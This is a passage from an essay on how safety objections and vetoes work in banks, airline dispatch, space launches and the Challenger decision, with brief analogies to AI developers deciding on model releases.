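Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied fewer companies over a longer period: the 72 listed companies among the 100 largest US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), from 1994 to 2009. These 72 held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007. For each year, they scored the strength and independence of each company's risk function on a Risk Management Index. According to Aebi and colleagues, who described an earlier version of the study, the index combined five variables, including whether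 the chief risk officer sat on the executive board.

The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year (12 or 13 days).

Companies with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli then compared each company with itself across the years from 1995 to 2010, which removes the effect of fixed differences between companies, such as a long-standing habit of caution. A higher index in one year was still associated with lower tail risk in the next. Outside the crisis years, the index was not associated with share returns.

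Ellul and Yerramilli tested these results against the sceptical view that banks appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors and leave real power with traders and executives. If that were true everywhere, the index should have made no difference to tail risk. But a bank may respond to a scare by cutting its risks and strengthening its risk function at the same time, in which case neither change causes the other. They ran further statistical tests and concluded that this could not explain the whole effect, but accepted that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

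Neither study isolates the effect of a veto. A chief risk officer who reports to the board may have a veto, an escalation right or only a regular slot on the agenda, and both studies would record the same reporting line in each case. The Risk Management Index measures the officer's standing in the company, which could reduce risk because colleagues listen to her, she can go to the board, or she can stop a transaction. Both studies measure the results of whole companies over months or years, so a good result does not show whether anyone objected to a particular product or what happened after an objection. To isolate the effect of a veto, researchers would need internal records of individual objections from banks that gave their risk officers different powers.

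## Joint consent of airline dispatchers and captains

US federal law allows a scheduled airline flight to leave only if the captain and an aircraft dispatcher both agree that it is safe. The dispatcher is a licensed employee who plans the flight from an office on the ground. Either can keep the aircraft at the gate by refusing to sign, and US airlines follow this procedure more than 20,000 times a day. Because these powers are set out in law, researchers don't have to guess at them, as they usually do when they study risk officers at banks.

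Captains and dispatchers share operational control, the authority to start, continue, divert or end a flight. The airline is responsible for operational control and exercises it through them. The rules are in Part 121 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. *Subpart T—Flight Operations* covers who is responsible for what, and *Subpart U—Dispatching and Flight Release Rules* covers the conditions a flight must meet before it leaves. Sections 121.533 and 121.535 make the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. The first applies to domestic flights and the second to "flag" operations, mostly scheduled international flights. Charters come under different rules.

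### From planning to two signatures

Suppose an airline plans to fly a Boeing 737 from Denver to Boston on a January afternoon, with snow expected. The dispatcher starts work on the flight a couple of hours before departure. She may not release it unless she is thoroughly familiar with the reported and forecast weather along the route.

The forecast for Boston is a cloud base of 1,500 feet and visibility of two miles. The aircraft can land in those conditions, but she must list an alternate airport unless the forecast shows at least 2,000 feet and three miles from an hour before arrival to an hour after. So she lists Albany. If the forecasts for Boston and Albany were both marginal, she would have to list a second alternate.

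She then works out the fuel. The aircraft must carry enough to reach Boston, go on to Albany and fly for another 45 minutes at normal cruising consumption. If Boston is 3 hours 40 minutes away and Albany another 35 minutes, the minimum is five hours of fuel. Her figures must allow for wind, expected traffic delays and a failed first approach at Boston. She also checks that the aircraft is airworthy. If an instrument is broken, the flight can leave only if the airline's approved equipment list allows the aircraft to fly without it.

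Next, Section 121.601 requires the dispatcher to give the captain all available reports and forecasts of weather that may affect the flight's safety, including turbulence, thunderstorms and wind shear near the ground, and to report any problems with airports or navigation equipment. The bank's risk officer, by contrast, got her test results on the afternoon before the launch.

The captain does his own checks. He finds out what has happened to each fault the previous crew entered in the maintenance log, makes sure the right charts are on board, and considers whether the aircraft needs de-icing. He also reviews the dispatcher's plan and decides whether he would fly it. He may think five hours of fuel is too little on a snowy day with a queue into Boston, and ask for another half hour.

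The resulting dispatch release is a short document that can take any form. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Dispatch release* section requires it to identify the aircraft and the trip, list the departure, destination and alternate airports, state the type of operation, such as instrument flight, and give the minimum fuel supply. For some long flights far from any airport, it must also give the permitted diversion time. Weather reports or forecasts accompany the release, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) they must be the latest available when the dispatcher and captain sign.

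The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.663 Responsibility for dispatch release* allows the captain and dispatcher to sign a flight's release "only if they both believe that the flight can be made with safety". The dispatcher may let someone else sign for her on a particular flight but may not delegate the decision to dispatch it.

### What a refusal does

Section 121.593 forbids anyone to start a domestic flight without a dispatcher's specific authorisation, so the flight cannot start if the dispatcher refuses or does nothing. A batch of medicine waits for the Qualified Person in the same way. The section makes an exception for stops of up to an hour at an intermediate airport that the release already names.

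If the captain refuses, he doesn't sign. The dispatcher must cancel the flight or dispatch it on new terms if either of them thinks it cannot operate safely as planned. She must therefore act on the captain's opinion even if she has checked the weather and thinks he is too cautious. The icing rule is stricter and forbids anyone to dispatch an aircraft if either the captain or the dispatcher expects icing that might make the flight unsafe.

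The dispatcher and captain can negotiate changes to the plan, such as adding fuel, choosing a different route or alternate airport, or waiting two hours for snow to pass. An operations manager who wants the aircraft in Boston that night can help with any of these, but cannot sign for the dispatcher or the captain.

But he might look for a different captain or dispatcher. The rules require the signature of "an authorized aircraft dispatcher" and do not forbid a second one from releasing a flight that the first has turned down. The same gap exists for Qualified Persons. The second dispatcher would still have to decide for herself that the flight was safe and sign the release.

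### Authority in the air

After departure, the captain is in command and responsible for everyone on board. The dispatcher monitors the flight, sends the captain new information, and still has a say in whether the flight continues.

Suppose snow closes Boston's runways while the flight is over Lake Erie, and the dispatcher concludes that the flight can't be completed safely. Under section 121.627 the captain may not continue towards Boston, even if he thinks the runways will reopen in time. The only exception is if he believes there is no safer procedure, perhaps because freezing rain has reached Albany and every other airport within range. The flight then counts as an emergency, and section 121.557 lets him take any action he considers necessary and depart from the regulations as far as safety requires.

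This is an override clause because it lets a named person, the captain, proceed despite an objection. It is narrow because he must believe that continuing is the safest option left, so he cannot use it just to avoid missed connections. If he departs from the rules, he must send a written report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, within ten days of returning to his home base.

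The dispatcher has less power in an emergency. If she learns of one first, she must tell the captain, find out what he has decided and have his decision recorded. She may declare an emergency and act on her own judgement only if she cannot reach him. The FAA (2010) stated in a legal interpretation that a dispatcher cannot declare an emergency against the captain's decision, because the captain keeps the final authority during flight.

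Moving the authority at take-off makes sense. While the aircraft is at the gate, the dispatcher and captain can safely take hours to settle a disagreement. In the air, the aircraft is using up fuel and has to land somewhere, so they cannot stop and wait until they agree. Joint consent works only if there is a safe state to stay in during a disagreement. The bank's loan service is in such a state until it opens on Friday.

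### How the American rule arose

In the mid-1930s the Bureau of Air Commerce, part of the US Commerce Department, regulated the airlines, ran many of the radio beacons they navigated by, and investigated their crashes. Kansas City was under low cloud when a TWA airliner flying east from Los Angeles arrived on 6 May 1935. Short of fuel, the plane headed for an emergency field in northern Missouri and hit the ground in fog, killing five people, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Bureau found fault with the weather forecast, the pilot and the airline's ground staff, who had let the flight continue with a defective radio.

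Cutting's Senate colleagues opened their own investigation, which harshly criticized the Bureau. More crashes followed in the next two winters, and in 1938 Congress passed the Civil Aeronautics Act, which moved airline safety to a new agency. The Act included aircraft dispatchers, along with pilots and mechanics, among the "airmen" the agency could license. This gave dispatchers a professional standing separate from their airline jobs.

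The Act dealt with licensing. The duty to agree comes from safety regulations that agencies wrote under the Act and its successors, so attributing the two signatures to one senator's death would be too simple. Much of the present wording dates from December 1964, and the FAA last amended the section on domestic flights in 1996.

### Systems in which the dispatcher only assists

Most countries base their rules on the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. Annex 6 to its founding convention makes the airline responsible for operational control. The airline may delegate this control to the captain, and also to a dispatcher if the method of control approved by its national authority uses one. Under Annex 6, the dispatcher helps the captain prepare the flight, helps draw up and file the flight plan, and supplies information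 during the flight. The captain approves the operational flight plan, and the dispatcher signs it only if the approved method requires it. European Union rules require airlines to exercise operational control but not to employ licensed dispatchers.

If the Denver flight operated under a system of this kind, the dispatcher could tell the captain that five hours of fuel was too little for the weather, and he could take off anyway. She would be an adviser, unless her airline had chosen to give her more authority.

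American law also has weaker versions of joint consent. For charters, the captain shares responsibility with the airline's director of operations. The captain may sign the release only when he and the person the airline has authorised to control the flight both believe it is safe. That person is a manager and need not be a licensed dispatcher. Under the rule against continuing an unsafe flight, only the captain's opinion counts on a charter. The same is true under *Continuing flight in unsafe conditions*, the equivalent rule in the Code of Federal Regulations for large aeroplanes that operators fly without offering seats to the public.

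None of this proves that joint consent is safer. European airlines have very low accident rates too, and countries with different dispatch rules also differ in training, aircraft, weather and inspection.

### LaMia Flight 2933

On 28 November 2016 a jet belonging to LaMia, a Bolivian charter company, ran out of fuel and crashed near Medellín in Colombia. It was carrying the Brazilian football team Chapecoense to a cup final, and 71 people died. Colombia's investigators concluded that LaMia's "inappropriate risk management" led to the empty tank that caused the crash, according to AFP's *Lack of fuel caused 2016 Brazil football team plane crash* (2018). They had already ruled out sabotage and mechanical problems. They also found that the aircraft was nearly 400 kilograms over its weight limit, DW reported.

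The flight plan showed the fuel shortage before take-off. It listed both the journey time from Santa Cruz in Bolivia and the aircraft's endurance, the time it could stay in the air on its fuel, as 4 hours 22 minutes. An American charter on such a route would have needed enough fuel for another tenth of the flight time, about 26 minutes, plus 30 minutes of holding. That makes about 5 hours 18 minutes, not counting the fuel to reach an alternate airport.

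Celia Castedo, who handled flight plans at Santa Cruz for Bolivia's air navigation agency, AASANA, noticed the matching figures. She told a Brazilian Senate inquiry that she had asked LaMia's dispatcher, Alex Quispe, three times to correct the plan, above all the fuel, according to the hearing transcript in the Senado Federal's *CPI sobre a situação das vítimas e familiares do acidente da Chapecoense* (2021). In an earlier statement, which a senator read out, she said that Quispe came back about 20 minutes before departure and told her the captain had decided to leave the plan as it was. He assured her that the flight would take less time than the plan showed and that the civil aviation authority had already approved it.

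Castedo maintained that she had no power to do more. She said that accepting a flight plan only acknowledged its receipt, and that only the civil aviation authority's inspectors could stop an aircraft. They worked on the apron, far from her office, and she had no way to contact them. Bolivian prosecutors accused her of negligence and of failing in her duties. According to Colombia Reports, Freddy Bonilla, Colombia's air safety secretary, said that neither LaMia nor the Bolivian authorities should have let the flight leave on that plan. His criticism does not settle the dispute, because "the authorities" could mean Castedo's agency, the inspectors or both.

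Her account deserves some caution because she gave it through an interpreter, while in custody and under investigation, and Quispe died in the crash, so he cannot confirm the conversations. But the figures in the plan do not depend on her memory.

If she is right about her powers, she had less than an escalation right. Under her job manual, she was to raise problems with the airline, so her objection went to the company whose plan she was questioning. She never spoke to the captain herself. Splitting the form made things worse, because by her account AASANA sent other air traffic offices only the upper half, with the route and speed. They received the lower half, with the endurance and the alternate airport, only if they needed it for a search and rescue. She said the civil aviation authority got a copy of the plan, but nothing in her testimony shows that an inspector read it before take-off.

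LaMia also had a dispatcher, who had signed the plan. According to Castedo, he treated the captain's word as the answer to her question, which a second signatory must not do. A senator pointed out that one of the pilots was a part-owner of the company and so stood to gain from skipping a fuel stop. Writing the American rule into Bolivian law would not have helped much if the dispatcher still saw his job as relaying the captain's answers.

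### What makes two signatures work

An American dispatcher has her own licence. To get it, she must be at least 23 and pass written and practical tests, and the FAA can take it away if she releases a flight she should have stopped. If her employer dismisses her, she can use the licence at another airline. A 2000 federal law also forbids airlines from retaliating against employees who report safety violations. She and the captain both still depend on the airline for their salaries and shifts, so they are more independent of each other than of the airline.

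The dispatcher and captain work from the same forecasts, fuel figures and maintenance records, which keeps most disagreements short. A captain who wants more fuel can point to the line in the forecast that worries him. But a bad forecast can mislead both, and then the second signature adds very little.

Because the minimums are written down, the dispatcher and captain don't have to debate whether 38 minutes of reserve fuel is close enough to the required 45. They save their judgement for questions the minimums don't settle, such as whether a line of thunderstorms will move off the route in time.

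Frequent practice also helps. A dispatcher may release dozens of flights in a shift, so refusing or changing one is routine, and she soon finds out whether the forecast storm arrived. A refusal also does little harm, because although an hour's delay costs the airline several thousand dollars and annoys 150 passengers, the flight usually leaves in the end.

The bank's loan service has almost none of this, for the same reasons that a veto suits it less well than it suits a batch of tablets. AI developers, including Anthropic, are in a similar position with a major new model. Anthropic's rules provide for joint approval by its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Agreed limits and shared test results would help, but the decision would still be rare and expensive.

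### Pressure from the schedule

In the best-documented case of pressure, the dispatcher favoured the schedule. On 31 January 2000 the crew of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, flying from Mexico to San Francisco, found that the horizontal stabiliser in the tail had jammed. The captain wanted to land in Los Angeles. The dispatcher told him that the airline would accept this for safety reasons, but warned that traffic restrictions could hold the aircraft there for an hour or more. The captain answered that he did not want to hear about traffic flow while he was worried about flying past suitable airports. He kept to his decision to land in Los Angeles, but the stabiliser mechanism failed completely before the aircraft got there, and all 88 people on board died.

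The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, traced the crash to badly lubricated parts in that mechanism, not to the conversation. The conversation still troubled the Board. According to an FAA circular on operational control, the NTSB asked the FAA to tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule. It also wanted FAA inspectors to check that dispatchers and maintenance controllers were giving pilots proper support when something broke.

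The dispatcher is not always more cautious than the captain. Joint consent handles this better than a dispatcher-only veto would, because the captain can also refuse. But it depends on both of them feeling free to refuse, and a remark from the office about delays can make them feel less free even if no one gives an order.

How often captains or dispatchers refuse a flight is hard to establish because airlines do not publish counts. Pilots and dispatchers can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, but reporting is voluntary, so the reports cannot be used to calculate a rate. Even an airline with complete records would struggle to count refusals, because so many end with the captain and dispatcher both approving the flight after another half hour of fuel is added.

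## Go/no-go polls and range safety in space launches

A crewed rocket needs many more people's agreement to leave than an American airliner, which needs two. Shortly before lift-off, the launch director, who runs the countdown, asks the person responsible for each major system whether it is ready. Each answers "go" or "no-go" for that system alone, judging it against launch criteria that engineers wrote long before. One no-go stops the launch unless someone resolves the problem within the launch window, the period in which the rocket can leave and still reach its target.

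The poll mostly protects the mission and its crew, while a separate authority, range safety, protects everyone else. Range safety sets limits on the danger to the public and can hold a launch or destroy a rocket that strays from its corridor. NASA's Artemis II mission, which sent four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, went through both.

### The polls before Artemis II

NASA polled its teams several times for Artemis II, each time before a step that was more expensive to undo. Michigan Public (2026) reported that every team answered "go" at a flight readiness review on 12 March, although a fault in the rocket's helium system had already prevented a launch planned for earlier that month. *Artemis II Ready to Go on April 1, Weather Permitting* (SpacePolicyOnline, 2026) reported that the Mission Management Team, the senior managers who oversee the mission, also gave a go on 30 March.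 The launch director, Charlie Blackwell-Thompson, was scheduled to poll her team on the morning of 1 April, before they loaded more than 700,000 gallons of propellant.

The final poll came 17 minutes before the planned launch, during a built-in 30-minute hold. NASA plans these holds so that teams can catch up and answer while the countdown is stopped. The astronauts also had a say, and Newsday quoted their commander, Reid Wiseman, telling the launch director that the crew was "go for launch".

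Each position in the poll has a narrow veto. A propulsion engineer can stop the launch over a leaking valve but not over the weather, and one no-go is enough, however many others say go. The launch director gives the final go and can also stop the launch when everyone else is ready. A company could hardly function if a dozen people could each veto the launch for any reason, but it can tolerate a dozen vetoes that each cover one system, even though needless stops add up across a poll. But the poll catches only the concerns people raise in it. Before the Challenger accident in 1986, engineers' objections never reached the launch director.

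### Criteria, waivers and holds

Many launch criteria are numerical limits. For Artemis II, the limits on peak wind near the ground ranged from 29 to 39 knots, according to FOX Weather. A weather officer who measures 42 knots reports a no-go without having to persuade anyone.

Sometimes a launch criterion is wrong for a particular case. Suppose one temperature sensor on a battery reads too high while the two sensors beside it read normal. The engineer at that console must report the violation and cannot waive the criterion alone. NASA's launch director takes problems beyond her authority to the Mission Management Team, which can approve a waiver, a recorded decision to launch outside the criterion for reasons specific to that day. So the engineer has a binding veto that the team can lift. The team cannot waive the range's safety rules, which are under the range commander's authority.

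To clear a hold, the team must repair the fault, show that it is harmless or obtain a waiver. The controller at that position then changes the answer to go. The team has less time to do this as lift-off approaches. Starlust's *Countdown to Artemis II* explains that the team could stop the clock at six minutes for as long as the launch window lasted. Between six minutes and 90 seconds, it could stop the clock for only three minutes before having to reset it to ten minutes. By then computers are doing most of the checking. In NASA's (2026) list of milestones, the ground computer passes control to the rocket's automatic launch sequence 33 seconds before lift-off, when there is no time left for a poll.

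### The range's separate authority

The US Space Force runs the Eastern Range, which tracks rockets launched from Florida and protects the public from them. At 5 p.m. on launch day, the range reported a problem communicating with Artemis II's flight termination system, which lets staff on the ground destroy the rocket by radio. NASA's *Artemis II countdown continues* (2026) said the launch would be "no-go" without assurance that the system would work. The rocket and its crew were otherwise ready, and the fault would have mattered only if the rocket had gone off course.

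The countdown continued. IBTimes UK's *NASA Artemis II Delayed?* quoted the NASA commentator Derrol Nail as saying, "At this moment the range is no-go ..." Continuing was sensible because the team could still reverse every step before lift-off. Engineers found another way to verify the system, and the range cleared the problem in roughly 15 minutes, according to KTVU's *Artemis II* (2026). The rocket launched that evening.

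Range safety also affects the schedule through routine maintenance. The termination system's batteries expire, and NASA replaced them during the helium repair so that the rocket could stay at the launch site longer, according to Central Florida Public Media's *NASA repairs Artemis II moon rocket ahead of possible April launch* (2026).

After lift-off, a flight control officer decides whether to destroy the rocket. Before the launch, analysts work out where debris would land from each point on the route and draw limit lines to protect populated areas. During the ascent, the officer watches a map that shows where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. If that point is about to cross a limit line, the officer sends the destruct command.

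The range safety officer answers to the range commander, not the launch director. Nobody on the mission team can order the officer to delay destroying an off-course rocket in case it recovers, and the officer's career does not depend on the mission's success. The officer has the same independence on crewed launches. If the Artemis II rocket had gone off course, an escape system would have pulled the crew's capsule clear first, but the officer would still have had to destroy the rocket.

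### Termination with no human decision

Many rockets now carry an automated system instead. An onboard computer works out the rocket's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, compares it with rules that engineers loaded before the launch, and fires the explosives if the rocket breaks one. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch from Florida in February 2017.

Automation removes the radio link that gave trouble on Artemis II, and nobody can hesitate or give in to pressure. But nobody can notice during the flight that a rule does not fit the situation either, so all the judgement goes into writing the rules. On the second full Starship flight, in November 2023, the upper stage's engines shut down and the automated system destroyed the stage "per flight safety rules", according to the FAA's (2024) letter closing the investigation.

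The first such flight, seven months earlier, had gone worse. Fortune (2023) reported that the automated system gave the destruct command, but the vehicle took nearly a minute to explode, much longer than expected. During that minute, the authority to destroy the rocket had no practical effect. Wayne Monteith, who had earlier run the FAA's commercial space office, told Aerospace America that he could not think of a bigger issue for SpaceX. SpaceX upgraded the system before the next flight.

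Because the computer only applies rules, companies and regulators now argue about when to terminate a flight as they draft those rules. Under current FAA rules, the flight safety limits must keep expected casualties at or below 0.01 for a failure that sends a rocket off course, or an average of at most one person seriously hurt or killed per hundred such failures. In November 2026 the FAA proposed letting operators switch off the ability to abort during one phase of a flight and switch it on again later, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). Operators may currently switch it off only when the conditions for doing so hold for the rest of the flight. The public can comment on the proposal until 9 December.

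### The safety official in a commercial launch

The law gives a commercial launch company's risk officer much less power than a range officer has. The FAA's rule, *§ 450.103 System safety program* in the eCFR, requires two positions for each launch. The mission director is responsible for conducting the launch safely and gives "final approval to proceed". The safety official may examine every part of the company's safety operations, independently monitors whether staff follow the rules, reports problems and has "direct access to the mission director".

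The rule then covers disagreement in one sentence: "The mission director must ensure that all of the safety official's concerns are addressed." A mission director who ignores a concern breaks the rule, but because the section does not define "addressed", a director may comply by hearing the concern, explaining why he disagrees and launching. The official therefore has good access and a right to escalate, but no veto. The section does not require a written answer or protect the official from dismissal.

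An older rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR 417.103*, was firmer on timing because it required the launch director to ensure that the official's concerns were addressed "prior to launch". This came close to requiring a hold until they were addressed. The newer section omits the phrase. A mission director would still struggle to argue that he could address a launch safety concern after liftoff, but the older text ruled out that argument.

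The current wording was in force in mid-August 2026, and the changes announced since then do not appear to affect it. The five proposals that the U.S. Department of Transportation announced in October mainly concern applications and safety analyses, judging by the changes it highlighted. Three proposals published in November concern casualty calculations and flight abort. A final rule published with them corrects six errors and, according to the FAA, does not change anyone's obligations. The wording could still change in 2027, when the department plans a "major regulatory overhaul".

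A company can give its safety official more power than the law demands. Its licence application must state who has the authority to approve public safety decisions, and the FAA expects companies to launch as their applications describe. In its *Notice of Proposed Civil Penalty* (2024), the FAA proposed to fine SpaceX $350,000 over a Falcon 9 launch in June 2023. SpaceX's approved plan included a readiness poll two hours before launch. The company asked to change the plan, learned that the FAA would not approve the change in time, and launched from a different control room without holding the poll.

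SpaceX denied breaking any regulation. It said that no rule requires a poll two hours before launch and that it polls its team later, before loading propellant, as Wall reported in *SpaceX blasts proposed FAA fines in complaint letter to Congress* (2024). The later time may well be better, but the FAA's case did not depend on timing, because the agency treated the two-hour poll as binding once SpaceX had put it in the plan. If the same kind of plan gave the safety official a veto, that would presumably bind the company too.

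The FAA also accused SpaceX of using an unapproved fuel depot for another launch that summer. According to Space Explored (2024), SpaceX pointed out that the FAA's representative in the control room had not halted the launch. SpaceX was in effect treating the regulator's silence as permission, while the FAA held that a launch needs approval in advance.

### Starship SN8

SpaceX and the FAA had already had a more serious dispute in December 2020, over the Starship SN8 prototype. SpaceX launched it from its own site at Boca Chica, Texas, which had no government range officers, and the company was mainly responsible for its own range safety.

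The FAA limits the expected number of casualties among the public to 0.0001 per launch, or one in 10,000 launches, and the risk to any one person to one in a million, as SpaceNews explained. The expected number of casualties depends on the weather as well as the rocket. Suppose a prototype has a one-in-ten chance of exploding, and an explosion in ordinary weather would seriously hurt or kill 0.0005 members of the public on average. The expected number is 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00005, half the limit. If the air bends the shock wave back towards nearby houses and raises the average to 0.003, the expected number becomes 0.0003, three times the limit.

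SN8 had a problem of this kind. The FAA had approved a launch on 8 December, but SpaceX called it off because of an engine fault. By the next day the weather had changed, and the FAA's models showed that a blast could endanger homes. The Verge's *SpaceX ignored last-minute warnings from the FAA before December Starship launch* (2021) used SpaceX's confidential report and letters between the company and the FAA to reconstruct what happened next.

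At 1:42 p.m. SpaceX asked the FAA to waive the limit. The FAA refused an hour later, and SpaceX stopped its countdown clock. Its director of launch operations soon restarted it, under "the impression that" the company's own data had settled the matter. Fifteen minutes before lift-off, the FAA said the data was insufficient. Minutes before lift-off, an FAA inspector on an open phone line warned the control room that a launch would violate the licence. Staff assumed he "did not have the latest information". An automatic timer launched the rocket, which flew for several miles and exploded on landing. Nobody was hurt, and no homes were damaged.

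The FAA had a binding legal veto and had refused three times. But it had no part in the countdown, and SpaceX could launch without any action by the FAA. A batch of medicine that a Qualified Person has refused stays in quarantine, whereas SN8 was on SpaceX's own launch pad with the countdown under way. The inspector's warning reached people who could stop the launch, but no SpaceX procedure required them to.

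The lack of damage from SN8's explosion does not vindicate the decision to launch. The rocket had burned most of its propellant by then, so the outcome is little evidence of what an explosion at take-off would have done. SpaceX told the FAA that the modelling software was sometimes inaccurate or too conservative, and it may have been right. But Monteith, then head of the FAA's space division, objected that SpaceX's alternative methods "appeared to be hastily developed to meet a launch window". A company that thinks a safety model is wrong should settle the matter with the regulator when no launch is pending.

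### What the FAA did afterwards

The FAA halted Starship launches for seven weeks and had SpaceX investigate itself, including its safety culture and launch-day decisions. SpaceX accepted more than a dozen corrective measures. It proposed to pause the countdown whenever an inspector reported a violation, and later launches needed a final "go" from a person instead of running on a timer. The FAA cleared the next prototype on 1 February 2021, and SpaceX flew it the next day.

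The FAA did not fine the company. According to The Verge's sources, investigators could not tell whether the violation was deliberate, and officials thought that grounding a company that was in a hurry would hurt it more than a trivial fine would. Two senior members of Congress, Peter DeFazio and Rick Larsen, wrote that they were disappointed that the FAA had not reviewed the event independently or, as far as they knew, taken any enforcement action. Monteith told a House hearing in June that he would not have let SpaceX fly again unless he was confident that it had fixed its procedures, SpaceNews reported.

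From 12 March the licence allowed test flights "only when an FAA Safety Inspector is present" at the site. SpaceX called off a launch attempt on 29 March because the inspector could not get there in time, according to SpaceNews, and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, complained about it on Twitter. The rocket flew the next day. The condition was crude, since it delayed a flight that nobody had called unsafe, but SpaceX obeyed it, unlike the refusals in December.

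### Why outsiders get the strongest protection

The astronauts on Artemis II chose to fly, and NASA could weigh their safety against the value of the mission. People living near a launch site did not choose the risk and have no position in the poll. A company bears most of the loss if it risks only its own rocket, but when a launch also endangers nearby homes, the company keeps the benefit and the residents bear much of the danger. This is a good reason to give someone outside the company the power to stop the launch. A safety official who works for the company and reports to its mission director is a poor substitute.

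Outside authorities can have divided loyalties too. The FAA has a legal duty to promote commercial spaceflight as well as regulate it. ProPublica found that these two duties left the agency under pressure during the Starship failures of 2025, which put airliners at risk from debris. The head of the FAA's space office at the time said the risk had stayed within the limits allowed by regulations.

Numerical limits make the range officer's veto easier to accept, as they do the Qualified Person's. The case for a veto is also stronger because a flight control officer has only seconds to act. That leaves no time to appeal to anyone, so either the officer or a computer must have full authority. On the ground, a hold usually delays the launch by a day or two.

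A new AI model can also harm people who had no say in its release, so the argument about outsiders applies to its developer too. The other two conditions mostly do not apply, because developers have no accepted way to calculate the expected casualties from a release, and they usually have days or weeks to hear an objection. That gives them time for an appeal, which a range officer never has.

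## Overriding a recorded no in the Space Shuttle programme

Overriding an objection means launching with proper authority while the objection still stands. In the bank example, the chief executive overrides the risk officer if he hears that 3% of forged documents get through, knows that she still opposes the launch, and opens the service on Friday anyway. If he shows her that a cap on loans makes the fraud tolerable and she withdraws her objection, he has persuaded her. If the head of lending opens the service before anyone has ruled on the objection, he has ignored it, as SpaceX's staff ignored the FAA's warnings about Starship SN8. A waiver sets aside a rule but need not override anyone, since everyone may agree to it, including the engineer who reported the violation.

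A defensible override needs a named person who accepts the risk, because when a committee decides collectively, there is no one person to question afterwards. As with any escalated objection, that person should read the dissent in the dissenter's own words and answer it in writing before the launch, so that the reasons cannot be adjusted to fit the result. The dissenter also needs a way to appeal while the launch can still be stopped.

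NASA's Space Shuttle flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews. Before one of those losses, managers got rid of an objection without anyone formally overriding it. Twenty years later, NASA's administrator overrode two of his most senior officials in writing.

### Challenger and the objection that disappeared

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints, and cold rubber is slow to spring into place.

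Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the contract. The two held a long teleconference on the evening before Challenger's launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, later reconstructed the call from testimony. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

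The engineers' evidence was thin. On that earlier cold flight, gas had blown past a seal and left grease that the engineer Roger Boisjoly described as "black just like coal". But a seal had also leaked a little on a flight at 75°F, and when someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said that with a 53-degree limit, the shuttle might not fly until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. In practice, Thiokol could therefore veto the launch as long as it kept objecting.

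Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, relying on tests in which damaged O-rings had still sealed and on a second ring behind the first. When the call resumed, Thiokol's booster manager, Joe Kilminster, said that temperature was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching.

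Before a launch, a contractor normally had to show that its hardware was ready. Lund told the Commission that this had switched during the evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The physicist Richard Feynman, one of the commissioners, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would all fail, because five of them held even on Challenger's last launch. Thiokol's data had not improved during those thirty minutes, but inconclusive data now favoured launching because the engineers had to prove that the hardware was not ready.

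Witnesses disagreed about how hard NASA had pushed Thiokol. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified to the Presidential Commission that the company "was directed to reassess all the data". Mulloy denied it and said that Thiokol itself had asked for the break. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against the views of its engineers to accommodate a major customer.

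### What senior officials did not hear

Marshall's deputy shuttle manager had suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle programme. Stanley Reinartz, the manager responsible for passing the matter up, decided against it. At about 11:30 that night, Reinartz and Mulloy phoned Aldrich to tell him that bad weather might stop ships from recovering the spent boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that the matter was resolved.

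Rogers later asked four officials, including Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, whether they had known of Thiokol's objection. None had. Thomas said he would not have launched below 53 degrees if he had known.

Mulloy argued that the problem should be handled at his level because the launch broke no written criterion, needed no waiver, and went ahead with the contractor's recommendation. This defence is weak because he had also controlled the earlier warnings. After damage to a seal on a 1985 flight, Marshall had placed a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor the head of space flight knew about the constraint or the waivers.

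Nobody at NASA overrode Thiokol. Marshall's managers argued until the company withdrew its objection, which left senior officials with no objection to accept or reject. Had Thiokol kept saying no, Hardy's promise would have stopped the launch, or someone more senior would have had to override the objection in his own name. Boisjoly did not dispute that managers may hear an engineer and then decide against him, but these managers worked for a supplier and made their decision during a call with its customer.

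At the end of the call, Reinartz also asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. The engineers in Utah had just lost the argument in front of their own bosses, so it was a poor moment to ask. McDonald kept arguing with the NASA managers in person, and they told him it was not his concern.

### Columbia and the technical authority

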